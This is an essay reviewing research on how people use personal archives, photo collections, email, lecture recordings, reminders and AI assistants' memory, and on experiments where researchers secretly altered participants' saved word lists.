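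Whittaker, Bergman and Clough (2010) interviewed 18 parents of young children for *Easy on that Trigger Dad*, choosing whichever parent looked after the family's digital photos. These parents had good reason to keep a usable archive. Sixteen of them volunteered that they took pictures for the long term, for instance so that their children could have them as adults.

The interviewer first asked each parent, away from the computer, to name important family events that they had photographed digitally more than a year earlier. He then asked them to find the pictures. The events were mostly birthdays and family trips, and had happened about three years earlier on average. The parents had no time limit and decided when to give up.

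The parents found pictures of 43 of the 71 events, or 61%. In 21 of the 28 failures, the parent still believed the pictures were on the computer or on a CD. In the other seven, the parent decided partway through the search that the family must have been using a film camera at the time. Successful searches took about two and a half minutes on average, and failed ones took nearly four. One parent felt "like a student who failed a test", and the interviewers felt they should reassure people that their collections were not unusual.

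The parents mostly blamed the number of pictures. They estimated that they deleted 10% on the camera and another 8% when they moved pictures to the computer, or about 17% in all. The four collections the researchers could count held an average of about 4,500 pictures. Some parents had also scattered their pictures across several places. One had five numbered external drives and had to work out which to try first. The three parents who used subfolders systematically found more than the rest. Neither descriptive folder names nor experience with photo software made a detectable difference, though a study of 18 people would detect only large effects.

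The parents had also expected to be familiar with their collections, since they had been at the events, taken the pictures and uploaded them. Windows XP showed a folder of pictures as a list of file names until someone switched it to thumbnails. Everyone preferred thumbnails, but the parents kept coming across folders that were still in list view. They had apparently not opened most of them since uploading the pictures. Because they so rarely went back to their old pictures, they had never discovered that they could no longer find them.

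People are much better at finding files they are currently using. For *The Effect of Folder Structure on Personal File Navigation*, Bergman, Whittaker and colleagues (2010) filmed the screens of 296 people, mostly students and staff at Sheffield University, as they looked through their folders for 1,131 files they had recently opened. The participants found 94% of the files, in about 15 seconds on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the parents, because the researchers chose files they were confident were still on the computer. Still, the gap is large, and lifelogs consist almost entirely of material that nobody has opened lately.

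Phones have since made photographs easier to search but far more numerous. *It's too much for us to handle* (2023) describes a repeat of the parents' task about a decade later. For pictures that people had moved into folders on a computer, the failure rate rose to 71%, from an average of 43% in the original study (the 39% above pools all the searches). For pictures in phone apps, which offered a timeline, search and face recognition, the failure rate was 29%. The two trends cancelled out, so overall people failed about as often as before and took about as long.

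This is probably the best evidence that better retrieval helps people find things from their own past. The evidence is observational, though. People chose which pictures to leave on the phone and which to move, and the ones on the phone may have been newer. An assistant should extend the gain to any collection it can access, but it can't search an unplugged drive, and it may inherit errors in the collection. The parents in the original study pointed out that a camera's date could be wrong after a change of batteries, and that some software dated folders by upload date.

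### Mementos around the house

Daniela Petrelli and Steve Whittaker asked 16 parents of young children to show them around their homes and pick out things that brought back important memories. All the parents owned digital cameras and had large digital archives, so the researchers expected them to choose many digital items. In their 2012 overview of this research, Whittaker and colleagues report that only one of the 159 chosen mementos was digital, a set of maps that a keen cyclist had made.

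When the researchers asked directly about digital mementos, the parents at first said they had only photographs. With more prompting, they remembered videos, emails from friends, collages and celebratory PowerPoint presentations.

Digital files are out of sight, but so were a quarter of the physical mementos, which the parents had to fetch from the backs of drawers and wardrobes. The parents weren't simply thinking of a time before computers either, since 46% of the physical objects related to the previous ten years. One in 159 is still a poor estimate of how much people value their digital records, because a house tour favours things one can walk up to. But the result shows that people can own a large archive and not think of it, even when someone asks them about their memories.

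More than a quarter of the chosen objects were things with an everyday use, such as cups, clocks and cookery books. One woman chose a broken mug that she had owned for nearly 20 years, and talked about working in publishing, living in London and buying her first house. She was reminiscing, which a search tool would not have helped her do. Whittaker and colleagues suggest that daily use keeps such objects evocative, and files in a folder aren't used that way.

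The same group then tried putting a digital archive into an object. Twenty-three people from six families who had recorded sounds on their summer holidays, from arguments to bubbles blown through a straw, came back a year later to hear them on a specially built radio. They laughed a good deal, the children fought over the controls, and participants preferred the radio to a computer or a dictaphone holding the same recordings. This suggests that people may ignore a record because of where it is kept, even when they enjoy what is in it. But each session lasted only about half an hour and took place at the researchers' invitation, so the study can't show that a family would keep using the radio at home.

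### Files, email and the preference for folders

*Improved search engines and navigation preference in personal information management* (Bergman, Beyth-Marom and colleagues, 2008) found that better desktop search had only a small and inconsistent effect on how people retrieved their files. The study compared Google Desktop with the older search tool in Windows XP, and Apple's Spotlight with its predecessor, Sherlock. Whichever tool they had, people estimated that they went through folders for 56–68% of the files they retrieved and searched for only 4–15%. They searched mainly when they had forgotten where a file was.

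Finding a file through folders may take less thought than searching for it. In *The use of attention resources in navigation versus search*, Bergman, Tene-Rubinstein and Shalom read lists of words to 62 people and had them find a file, either through folders or by searching. The participants remembered more of the words when they had used folders, which suggests that searching had taken more of their attention. Searching requires a person to come up with the right words, rather than just recognise the next folder or file to open.

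The preference is weaker for email. Jones, Wenning and Bruce (2014), in *How Do People Re-find Files, Emails and Web Pages?*, watched 17 people return to items they had viewed a few weeks earlier. They tried search first for 6% of the files but 42% of the emails. People whose computers had more advanced search also tended to search more, contrary to what Bergman's group had found, although the difference only just passed a one-sided test. Cecchinato, Sellen and colleagues (2016), in *Finding Email in a Multi-Account, Multi-Device World*, had 16 people keep diaries and found that they went through folders for work email but searched for personal email, which they had filed less carefully. So people seem to use folders when they have filed things in them, not because they dislike search.

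Filing email doesn't appear to be worth the effort. *Am I wasting my time organizing email?* (2011), another study that Whittaker led, logged more than 85,000 actions that 345 long-term users of an email program took to find old messages. Scrolling was the most common method. People with complex folder systems relied on them, but they were slower and no more successful. Searching worked better, as did threading, which groups the messages in a conversation. According to Lifehacker, finding a message took 58 seconds on average through folders and 17 by search. People chose their own method for each message, so some of that gap may be because they used folders for messages that were harder to find.

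This seems to conflict with the photo study, where the few parents with careful subfolders did better. But an email arrives with a sender, a date and searchable text, while a photograph in 2010 had little more than a file name, so somebody had to add the description by hand. Software can now describe photographs, so an assistant's users can probably stop filing emails and photographs without losing much.

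All these studies compare ways of finding old material, but don't measure how often people want it. *The Lifetime of Email Messages* (Alrashed, Awadallah and Dumais, 2018) has the best data on this, from 100,000 people who used Outlook at work over four months in 2017. People visited most emails only once, and about a third more than once. The median time between visits was 18 minutes, and for 36% of the revisited messages, the first and last visits were no more than five minutes apart. Four months of logs can't capture someone returning to an email after two years, but they do show that much apparent archive use is people finishing the day's work.

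Alrashed and colleagues also asked 395 Microsoft employees about the last email they had gone back to. This time 29% of the messages were more than a month old, probably because people don't count reopening a message from ten minutes ago as going back to it. Most wanted information, such as instructions or a document, and 72% had used search. Nearly all had found the message. People do sometimes need old email, and ordinary search seems to serve them fairly well.

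### Recordings of meetings and lectures

Recordings of meetings and lectures ought to be useful, since people know in advance that they will need some of what is said. Filochat, a system that Hewlett-Packard's laboratories tested in the early 1990s, linked a person's digital notes to a recording of the meeting. In laboratory experiments and a field trial, it worked better than paper notes or a dictaphone for recovering what people had said. A group of regular users liked it because it let them write accurate minutes.

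Later, more ambitious systems were less popular. They recorded meetings with several video cameras, captured slides and whiteboards, and used software to summarise the speech and pick out decisions and tasks, but few people used the results. In another evaluation, lecture recordings did not significantly improve students' grades.

Whittaker and colleagues had more success with two tools for students. ChattyWeb recorded a lecture while the student took handwritten notes on the same device. Clicking on a note later played what the lecturer was saying when the student wrote it. PiccyWeb did the same with photographs of slides or the whiteboard. The researchers tested the tools with 98 students, in a laboratory study and in field trials over two years of a university course. Students used the recordings heavily, and use rose in each of the four weeks when coursework was assessed.

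Students who used the tools more often got better final grades, even after the researchers adjusted for ability and native language. But students chose how much to use the tools, and conscientious students are likely both to replay lectures and to do well. In a more controlled comparison, 35 students scored higher on quizzes about earlier lectures when they used the tools than when they used handouts and their own notes, or relied on memory alone. This shows that they could find answers in the recordings, but not whether they had learned more.

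In a further trial with 25 students, some versions of the tools showed which passages the class had replayed most, by enlarging the photographs or turning the notes bold and red. The average session lasted 462.1 seconds with these versions and 10.9 seconds with the plain ones. All versions had the same recordings, which students reached through the same notes and photographs.

The size of that difference should be treated with caution because students had used the plain tools extensively in the earlier trials, when there was nothing better. The eleven seconds may partly measure how quickly they abandoned the plain version for the improved one. Whittaker and colleagues also conclude that the feedback improved grades, but their data don't establish this. Coursework grades correlated with the number of sessions on the feedback versions (r = 0.51) and not reliably with sessions on the plain ones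 (r = 0.21). But the students again decided how much to use each version, and they all used the plain ones so little that a correlation with grades would have been hard to detect.

The same feature would be difficult to build for a private archive. The software could learn which parts of a lecture mattered because a whole class needed the same lecture for the same coursework. Nobody else studies one person's emails and photographs, and the owner looks at them too seldom to leave much record of which ones matter. An assistant therefore has to guess what is important from far less evidence.

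### Effort, need and forgetting to look

These studies help show whether people neglect their archives because searching is hard, which an assistant could fix, or because they rarely need what is in them.

Some of the evidence suggests that people use their archives less when finding things takes effort. The parents badly wanted their pictures but failed to find two in five, and one said it was easier to give up on seeing them altogether. People failed far less often with phone apps that could search and recognise faces than with folders. In a laboratory study of memory aids, people also preferred a quick tool to a slow one with an equally complete record.

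But at least as much evidence suggests that people have limited need for their archives. People mostly return to an email within the hour or not at all. Students turned to lecture recordings when coursework was due. Few people used the meeting archives, even with search and summaries, so good access tools were not enough.

The desktop-search studies, which critics of lifelogging have also used to make this point, support it less well. Bergman and colleagues measured the share of retrievals made by searching, which could stay the same even if people retrieved more files overall. Someone who can reach a file through folders in 15 seconds has no reason to switch to searching. The meeting archives are better evidence, because people can't browse an hour of speech the way they browse a folder.

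A third explanation is that people don't think to look. The parents on the house tours had forgotten that they had digital mementos. In the photo study, one participant's wife suggested searching for the name of a folder, and her husband and the interviewer were both surprised when it worked at once. He had a reason to search and it took little effort, but he hadn't thought of it. Better search can't help people who don't think to use it, but an assistant that looks through the archive on its own initiative might.

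An assistant should therefore help most with things that people already want and can't find, and there may not be many of these. The parents had last retrieved an older family picture 39 days earlier, on average. If that is roughly how often they look, and a search takes three minutes, perfect retrieval would save each of them a few minutes and some frustration every month or two. People who expect to fail may look less often than they would like, so demand could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to make looking back a daily habit.

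An assistant draws on old records even when its user has no wish to look back, so software may come to use personal archives constantly while their owners visit them no more than before. The older studies covered only how people use archives, so they don't show how well this works.

### How people use an assistant's memory

Research on how people use AI assistants' memory began to appear in 2025, and most of it is about what gets stored. Many people have this memory without having asked for it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok among the assistants that have memory on by default, and Mistral's assistant as an exception.

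People seldom tell ChatGPT what to remember. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 80 regular users, who had requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved or changed a memory 2,050 times, but the user had just written something like "remember" or "save" in only 84 of those cases (4%). Fifty-five of the 80 users had never made such a request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) looked for similar commands in several languages, allowing for typing errors, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and also found them before fewer than 5% of memory updates.

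Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, gives an even lower figure. He found signs of a request in 0.6% of 12,112 memories. He had a language model label the memories, whereas the other researchers searched users' messages for certain words, which may explain the difference. His donors probably overlap with Zaman and Hoque's, so these are not three independent results. Word matching also misses unusual phrasings and can pick up a "store" or "note that" that had nothing to do with memory. But even if the true figure were several times higher, ChatGPT would have saved most memories without being asked.

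That makes an assistant's memory more like a lifelog than a photo collection, which its owner built up one picture at a time. People may still want the memory, since they have little reason to ask ChatGPT to save things it saves anyway. The donated data also mostly reflect the older list of saved memories. Now that ChatGPT builds its profile of the user in the background, the share of memories that people request matters less than whether they ever check that profile.

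The limited evidence suggests that many users don't review what an assistant remembers about them. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*, and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. People who regularly looked through their memories would not have been surprised. Garimella points out that users can delete a memory afterwards, but only if they know to look. Those who do look face a tedious job because they have to repair the memory "one memory at a time" (*What should AI forget?*, 2026). The parents with thousands of photographs faced a similar job and had no spare time to do it.

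Some people open a new chat so that an assistant won't use what they said earlier. This clears the context window, but if memory is on, the assistant can bring the same material back. In the 18 interviews behind *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), several people believed that the memory lasted only as long as the chat. Users who believe this may open a new chat to reset a model that keeps following a bad instruction. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), based on interviews with users of AI companions, describes someone who started a new conversation to keep an earlier personal problem out of a new task.

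Interviews with about 20 people can reveal a misunderstanding like this but not how common it is. None of these studies measures how often people open the list of memories, correct an entry, or ask about something from months ago. The companies that run the assistants could presumably measure this from their logs.

For now, the way the parents treated their photographs may be the closest guide to how people will treat an assistant's memories. The parents valued their collections but seldom opened them, so they did not know what state the collections were in. Assistants' users may well do the same, but neglect could harm them more, because ChatGPT can use a mistaken memory in its next reply, while a badly labelled folder of holiday pictures has no effect until somebody opens it.

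## Experiments on when people hand over remembering

People often don't use their archives because they don't think to look. In an experiment, researchers can remove that obstacle by putting a record within reach and asking a question. They then see whether people check the record or answer from memory. Other experiments test how much people remember themselves when they expect to have a record.

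### Memory against notes and recordings

*Software or wetware?* (Kalnikaite and Whittaker, 2007) reports an experiment on when people hand over remembering. Vaiva Kalnikaite's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Re-thinking Lifelogging*, gives the fullest account. Twenty-five people listened to stories of about three minutes each, written to sound like news from an old friend. For each story, they had a dictaphone, pen and paper, a handheld computer program called ChittyChatty, or no aid. ChittyChatty linked the listener's notes to a recording, as ChattyWeb later did for lectures.

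Participants answered questions on the same day, a week later and a month later. Some questions were about exact details, such as how many first prizes the dogs had won, and others were about the gist, such as whether dog breeding seemed like hard work. Before each answer, participants rated their confidence that they could remember without the tool, then chose whether to use it.

The more confident people were in their own memory, the less they used the tools. Whittaker and colleagues report a correlation of −0.50 over about 900 answers, and the thesis reports −0.54. Confidence therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in use, though that is a lot for a single rating. Asking people about their confidence just before they chose may also have encouraged them to base their choice on it.

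People's use of a memory aid also depended on how quickly they could find things in it. The dictaphone and ChittyChatty both captured every word, but people used ChittyChatty more because they could jump to the right place. They used the dictaphone no more than their paper notes, which were incomplete but quick to scan. Some people with a full recording answered from memory even when they doubted they could remember. People also used the dictaphone more for exact details than for the gist, presumably because a rough answer wasn't worth the trouble of finding the passage.

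Answers from the recordings were more accurate than answers from memory, especially after the first day. Answers from paper notes were, on average, less accurate than answers from memory. But people relied on memory mainly when they felt sure, so they used it for the easier questions. This favours memory in all these comparisons, so the result for paper notes doesn't mean that taking notes is worse than doing nothing.

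### When looking something up is worth it

A simple rule can illustrate the trade-off between confidence, accuracy and speed. The rule and its numbers are made up for illustration here and do not come from the experiment. Let *a* be how accurate a person believes the record to be, *c* her believed chance of remembering correctly, *V* the value of being right, and *k* the cost of looking. Consulting the record is worth *aV* − *k* to her, and relying on memory is worth *cV*. She should therefore consult the record when

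(a − c)V > k

Equivalently, *c* must be below *a* − *k*/*V*. Suppose the record seems 95% accurate (*a* = 0.95) and a right answer is worth 10 (*V* = 10). If the effort of looking counts as 3 on the same scale (*k* = 3), as it might with a long recording, she should look only when she puts her chance of remembering below 0.65. If it counts as 0.2, as it might with an assistant that answers in seconds, she should look whenever that chance is below 0.93.

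Much of what people half remember about their own lives probably falls between those two thresholds. For example, they may be fairly sure of a restaurant's name or of what they promised a colleague. The rule predicts that easy lookup will make consulting the record nearly universal, because as *k* approaches zero, people should look whenever they think the record is more accurate than their memory.

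The 2007 experiment gives this prediction some support. Even when participants were very confident, they were more likely to check ChittyChatty or their paper notes than the dictaphone. But if being right is worth almost nothing, checking isn't worthwhile even at a cost of 0.2. And because *a* is only what the person believes, someone who overrates the record will consult it too often.

### Setting reminders

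People face the same choice in prospective memory, when they decide whether to set a reminder or trust themselves to remember. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022), a review of a decade of experiments, reports that forgetting to do something made up 50–70% of everyday memory failures in diary studies. This supports Sellen and Whittaker's emphasis on prospective memory.

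Most of these experiments use a task that Sam Gilbert devised. Participants see numbered circles in a box on a screen and drag them to the bottom in order. At the start they receive an extra instruction, such as to drag number 3 to the top instead. They can hold this in mind, or they can set a reminder by moving the 3 next to the top edge straight away, much as people leave a parcel by the front door. Participants set more reminders when they had three instructions to remember instead of one, and when arithmetic questions interrupted them. Without reminders, they also forgot more in these conditions.

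The delay in this task is only seconds, much shorter than for remembering an appointment, but Gilbert also tested longer delays by offering participants small bonuses for visiting a web page two, five and seven days later. Their scores on the circles weakly predicted how many bonuses they remembered to collect. The more traditional tests of prospective memory in the same study were weaker predictors.

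A later version of the task measures whether people use reminders more often than they should to get the best score. On each round, participants choose between using their own memory for 10 points per remembered item and using reminders for fewer points per item. Someone who remembers 55% of items unaided and all of them with reminders can expect 5.5 points per item from memory, so she should turn down reminders at 5 points and accept them at 6. The researchers calculate each participant's threshold from rounds in which she could not choose whether to use reminders. Studies have repeatedly found that people choose reminders more often than they should.

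One reason people hand over remembering is low confidence in their memory. Participants tend to underestimate how well they will remember, and those who expect to do worse set more reminders, whatever their real ability. Boldt and Gilbert found the same pattern in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (2019) among people who had received no instructions about reminders and thought of using them on their own.

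Another experiment manipulated confidence to test whether it causes the choice, which these correlations alone wouldn't prove. The researchers told some participants "Well done – excellent work!" and others that there was room for improvement, for the same level of performance. They also varied how hard the practice rounds were. Praise and easy practice made people more confident without making them more accurate, and the more confident they became, the less they relied on reminders. Compared with the 2007 correlation, this is better evidence that people decide by how good they think their memory is.

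But participants who had received both the praise and the easy practice still set too many reminders, even though they were overconfident. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to a wish to avoid mental effort. They cite an experiment in which paying people for their performance reduced the excess but did not eliminate it. If people had only misjudged their memory, the payment should have made no difference.

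"Too many" here means only that people gave up points. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* defines the best strategy as using tools "as often as necessary but as seldom as possible", and counts effort among the disadvantages. A participant who gives up half a point to avoid straining to remember may be making a reasonable choice. The excess is clearly a mistake only when it happens because people underrate their memory.

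The effort of remembering also strengthens the prediction about easy lookup. If remembering takes effort *e*, the illustrative rule becomes (*a* − *c*)*V* > *k* − *e*. With *a* still at 0.95, *V* at 10 and *k* at 0.2, an *e* of 0.7 raises the threshold from 0.93 to 1, so the person consults the record even when she is almost certain she remembers. When looking something up is easier than remembering it, people may consult a record that is less accurate than their own memory.

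Habit also affects whether people use reminders. In one experiment, participants who first had to use either reminders or their own memory tended to stick with that method when they could later choose. So people who get used to asking an assistant may go on asking when they don't need to, and people who have always relied on memory may be slow to start using one.

Older people did worse than younger people at remembering instructions unaided, and when they could set reminders, they did not set enough to close the gap. In one study the older adults were overconfident, while the younger adults judged themselves fairly accurately. An assistant that gives reminders only when asked would therefore fail to remind some of the people who most need it.

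### Sending an email two days later

Younger people also seem to overrate their memory when they have to remember something for days instead of seconds. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling* (2026), Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues asked 152 Portuguese university students to email a researcher at 7 p.m. two days later. A third of them set a reminder, a third scheduled the email to go out automatically, and a third relied on memory. The email arrived within 15 minutes of the right time for 84% of those with a reminder, 92% of those who scheduled it and 37% of those relying on memory.

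At the start, the students relying on memory rated their confidence at an average of 65 out of 100. If that is roughly a probability, they expected to succeed nearly twice as often as they did. The gap is somewhat misleading because the study counted an email sent at 7:20 as a failure. Still, people who underrate their ability to remember something for a few seconds may overrate their ability to remember it for a few days, and most reminders that matter in ordinary life span days. So the excess of reminders in Gilbert's task is weak evidence that people set too many in general.

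The scheduled email is the closest of the three to an AI agent that carries out a task for its user. With a reminder, the student doesn't have to keep track of the time, but she still has to send the email. Once she has scheduled it, she doesn't have to remember anything. Students who had scheduled the email reported thinking about it 2.6 times over the two days, compared with 5.8 times for those relying on memory. People presumably want such a tool so that they can think about the task less, but this also makes them less likely to notice a failure, and four of the 51 scheduled emails did not go out on time.

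### The Google effect

The best-known claim about what people lose by relying on a record comes from *Google effects on memory* (2011), which reports four experiments by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner. People typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who thought it had saved the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who thought it had erased them. When people expected to have access to information later, they remembered less of it and more about where to find it. In another experiment, hard questions seemed to make people think of computers.

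The name "Google effect" is misleading, because the experiments that tested recall of the statements did not involve Google. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out at the time that the study didn't use the internet, and that writing the statements in a notebook might have had the same effect. This hardly matters for predicting how people will use an assistant's memory, since a private record is closer to a notebook than to a search engine.

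The failed replications concern the experiment that tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Participants answered trivia questions, some easy and some hard (did Benjamin Franklin give piano lessons?), and then named the colours of words. In the original experiment, participants were slower to name the colour of computer-related words such as "Google" after hard questions, as if the meaning distracted them. A large replication project repeated this with 234 people and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected to several details of the replication, including the repetition of words and the use of computer terms from 2006.

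Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, tried to address those objections. He showed each word only once and used newer terms such as WhatsApp and Spotify. After hard questions, the 89 people he analysed responded to computer words in 821 milliseconds and to other words in 825. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

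We therefore have little reason to believe that hard questions automatically make people think of the internet. But neither replication tested whether people remember less of what they expect to look up. Several later experiments support that claim, as do the original ones, and it has held up much better.

### Remembering less when a record is available

In *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, Kelly and Risko (2022) set up a situation similar to losing one's phone. Participants saw 20 words one at a time and typed each into a list. In the first three rounds they had the list during the memory test, so they learned to trust it. In the fourth round, half of them knew before they studied the words that they wouldn't have the list, and the other half found out only at the test.

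In the first experiment, with 90 people, those who expected to have the list recalled 24% of the words, while those who did not expect to have it recalled 47%. In the second, with 110 people, the figures were 26% and 43%. Both groups typed the same kinds of words into the same kind of list, so the difference came from expecting to have the list rather than from making it.

Part of the explanation may be that people don't bother to learn what they can look up. Participants who knew they would lose the list spent between half a second and a second longer on each word than in the previous round, while the others hardly changed. Those who knew were also about twice as likely to report using a memory strategy, such as making up a story that linked the words. But extra study time accounted for only about a quarter of the difference in recall, and strategy use for about two fifths. These are rough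 measures of effort, so effort may matter more than they suggest. Kelly and Risko also wonder whether the shock of losing the list made it harder to think.

Earlier experiments by the same group found that when people relied on a record, they still remembered striking items and the general theme of a list, and mostly lost specific details. A patient who expects her assistant to keep the details of a medical appointment will probably remember that the doctor changed her medication, but may forget the dose.

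The effect is large by the standards of psychology. Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025), in *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?*, report that the loss in free recall is often at least 0.8 standard deviations (*d* ≥ 0.80). At 0.8, the average person who expects no record would outscore about 79% of those who expect one.

In their own five experiments, people had to recognise words instead of recalling them, and here the loss was small. It affected only recollection, not the sense of knowing that a word had been on the list. Participants did not predict any loss. When an assistant mentions an event, its user may well find it familiar without remembering much of it, and may not notice that anything is missing.

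Other kinds of records can have a similar effect. *Digital amnesia* (2026) reports that people remembered works of art considerably worse if they had taken screenshots of them than if they had only looked. Taking a screenshot may simply distract people from the art. SenseCam, which took most of its pictures automatically, did not impair memory in this way in the 2007 experiment, but the students also had no particular reason to think they could rely on the pictures instead of remembering.

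A rough calculation shows how much this matters when an assistant sometimes fails. ChatGPT's memory missed about one fact in six in OpenAI's own tests. Suppose a person recalls 25% of items when she expects a record and 45% when she doesn't, as in Kelly and Risko's experiments. If the record holds five items in six, she has about 87% of the items (83% from the record, plus a quarter of the remaining 17% from memory). Without a record she has 45%. If she had the record but still tried to learn the items, she would have about 91%.

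The calculation suggests that people who rely on an imperfect record lose little on average compared with what they gain from it, although lists of words are very different from facts about a person's life. But the average obscures the most serious losses, such as the dose of a medicine, which could be dangerous to lose rather than just a nuisance like the address of a café. The user may have no way of knowing in advance which details the assistant will miss.

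### What offloading frees people to remember

Storm and Stone (2015) also found that saving one file helped people learn the next. The usual explanation, which Richmond (2024) describes, is that saving frees mental resources for material people haven't saved. If so, people recall saved material poorly partly because they sensibly choose to spend their effort elsewhere.

Saving some information doesn't always help people remember the rest. In *Age group and experience impact partial cognitive offloading* (2026), participants chose some words from a list to save and had to remember the others. After practice, younger adults remembered the unsaved words better, but older adults did not. Older adults still did better overall because they could consult the saved words.

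The Portuguese students did not benefit either. They had watched a three-minute news report straight after setting up their reminders or emails, and two days later they had to describe it. Those who had scheduled the email and could forget about it recalled no more of the report than the rest. They didn't know there would be a test, so they had no reason to use any spare capacity on the report. Saving seems to help when people are trying to learn something else at the time. An assistant that handles a user's appointments may help her concentrate on a lecture if she wants to learn the material.

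### Forgetting a detail and losing the ability to remember

People who rely on a record may forget what is in it. More worryingly, years of relying on one could make them worse at remembering in general. Most of these experiments last under an hour, or a few days at most, so they can test only the first possibility.

Kelly and Risko's results count slightly against the second, at least over minutes. The participants who recalled nearly half the words on the fourth round had also relied on their lists for the first three. They had stopped making an effort to remember, but they still had the ability and used it as soon as they knew they would need it.

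*Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) describes a recent experiment in which reminders affected later performance. It was run by Craig Fellers and Benjamin Storm, the same Storm who reported the benefit of saving. Students did a word task while remembering two extra instructions, such as pressing the space bar when they saw a three-syllable word. Some had a prominent reminder for one of the instructions. Everyone then repeated the task without reminders.

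The reminders worked almost perfectly while they lasted, but they did not help people with the other instruction, and in the second experiment they made people worse at following it. Once the reminders were gone, the people who had used them remembered less often than those who had relied on memory throughout. Fellers and Storm conclude that the reminders had deprived their users of practice.

The experiment in Setionago's article is better evidence that people failed to improve at this particular task than that their memory got weaker, which is what the headline suggests. Gilbert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which using reminders had no effect on later performance without them. The two results may be compatible if practice helps more with spotting three-syllable words than with keeping track of a few circles. Neither experiment shows how five years of reminders would affect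 someone's memory for names or appointments.

Skills sometimes suffer when a tool replaces practice. Satellite navigation helps drivers find their way but can make it harder for them to learn the route, as Kazatchkova, Skorburg and Fiacconi (2026) note in *How does offloading generative processes to ChatGPT impact learning and memory?* But Gilbert and colleagues argue that fears about long-term harm are overstated, and that people who refuse useful tools also lose out. In one of their experiments, participants forgot about 45% of their intentions without reminders and about 5% with them. An older person who gives up reminders to keep her memory in shape would be sure to forget many more intentions, and nobody has demonstrated the long-term harm she is trying to avoid.

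Kalnikaite's year-long trial of ChittyChatty, with three people who used it at work, is the closest these studies come to long-term evidence. At first the participants took full notes, as they would have on paper. After a few months they relied on the recording and the volume of their notes fell by almost half. One of them just drew an asterisk when something important came up. All three were keen on the tool from the start, and Kalnikaite didn't test their unaided memory, but the change fits the idea that people make less effort as they come to trust a record.

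None of these experiments used an AI assistant as the record. Kazatchkova and colleagues come nearest, but they study people who use ChatGPT to produce material, not to store it. Participants in the older experiments knew what was in the record because they had typed the list or set the reminder themselves, whereas ChatGPT's users often don't know what it has saved. They may make no effort to remember something it never saved, just as Kelly and Risko's participants made no effort to remember the list they lost. Or they may keep remembering things themselves because they don't know they could ask ChatGPT.

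## Experiments on trusting a wrong or incomplete record

The participants who lost their lists knew it at once. But when a record is wrong or incomplete, its owner has to notice the problem herself, and if she has relied on the record, she may remember too little to do so.

### Secretly altered lists

Before running the lost-list experiments, Evan Risko's group at the University of Waterloo tested whether people notice when someone tampers with their list (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019, *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*). Students listened to about twenty unrelated words and typed each one into a text file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards by sevens. When they got the file back, they wrote down the words they had heard and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100%. The file was unchanged in the first three rounds.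 In the fourth, a researcher behind a partition typed an extra word into it while the students were counting.

All 72 students in the first experiment copied out the extra word, but 19 gave it a confidence of zero. They may have copied it because they thought they were supposed to copy whatever was in the file. Students who had the extra word in the middle of their list gave it an average confidence of 79%, not far below the 89% for words they had really heard. Those who had it at the top gave it only 46%.

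The researchers then asked whether anything had stood out about the final list. Of the students with the extra word in the middle, 86% showed no sign of having noticed it. Even when the researchers said they might have added a word, only 28% of these students could pick it out, compared with 53% of those who had it at the top. A guess would have been right about 5% of the time. In a later, larger experiment, the word's position made little difference.

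Two further experiments tested whether the extra word had entered the students' own memories. After the fourth round, the students took a surprise test without the file, judging whether various words had been on the final recording. In a group of 40 students, 60% accepted the extra word, compared with 66% for words that had been on the recording and 2.5% for entirely new ones. In a group of 120, 78% accepted the extra word when they had the file, and about 47% still accepted it without it.

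These figures may overstate how often people formed a false memory of hearing the word. They had read it in their file a minute or two earlier, so it was bound to seem familiar. In the same tests, they also wrongly accepted 35–40% of the words from the previous round, so many of them may have just confused where they had come across the word. The difference matters less in practice, since a patient whose notes list the wrong dose will take it whether she falsely remembers her doctor saying it or confuses the notes with what her doctor said.

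Risko and colleagues offer three reasons why the students missed the change. They had made little effort to learn the words, so they had little to compare the file with. They knew they had made little effort, so an unfamiliar word didn't alarm them. They also had good reason to think the file was reliable. Some doubt may still have registered. In the third experiment, people who accepted an extra word in the middle of the list took about 1.6 seconds to do so, compared with 1.1 seconds for a real word in the same place.

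The students had typed their lists less than a minute before, and people should be easier to mislead about something they recorded months ago. But a false entry about someone's own life has to fit with everything else that person knows, while any word fits into a list of random words. Risko and colleagues also describe a 2016 experiment that is closer to an assistant misreporting what its user said. People watched a crime, picked the culprit from a line-up and later saw doctored versions of their own answers. The doctored answers influenced their later reports, but apparently far less often than in the word-list experiments.

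### Giving people a reason to doubt the record

In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) repeated the manipulation, but after the fourth round they told participants which word the researchers had added to the file. In the fifth round they added a word again. Among 32 students, acceptance of the extra word fell from 94% to 72%.

In a second experiment, 160 people took part online, with instructions to type only words they believed they had seen. Half received a notice about the tampering, and the share of this group who typed the extra word fell from 78% to 41%. In the other half it fell from 65% to 58%. The two groups differed by chance before the notice, so the notice probably reduced the share by between 17 percentage points (the gap between the groups in the last round) and 30 (the difference between the two falls).

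People accepted true entries about as often after the notice as before it. The students accepted the real comparison word every time, and the online group typed it 93% of the time before the notice and 90% after. Pereira and colleagues suggest that people became stricter about accepting entries but still accepted most real words because they felt familiar. However, two in five people still typed the extra word one round after learning exactly what the researchers had done.

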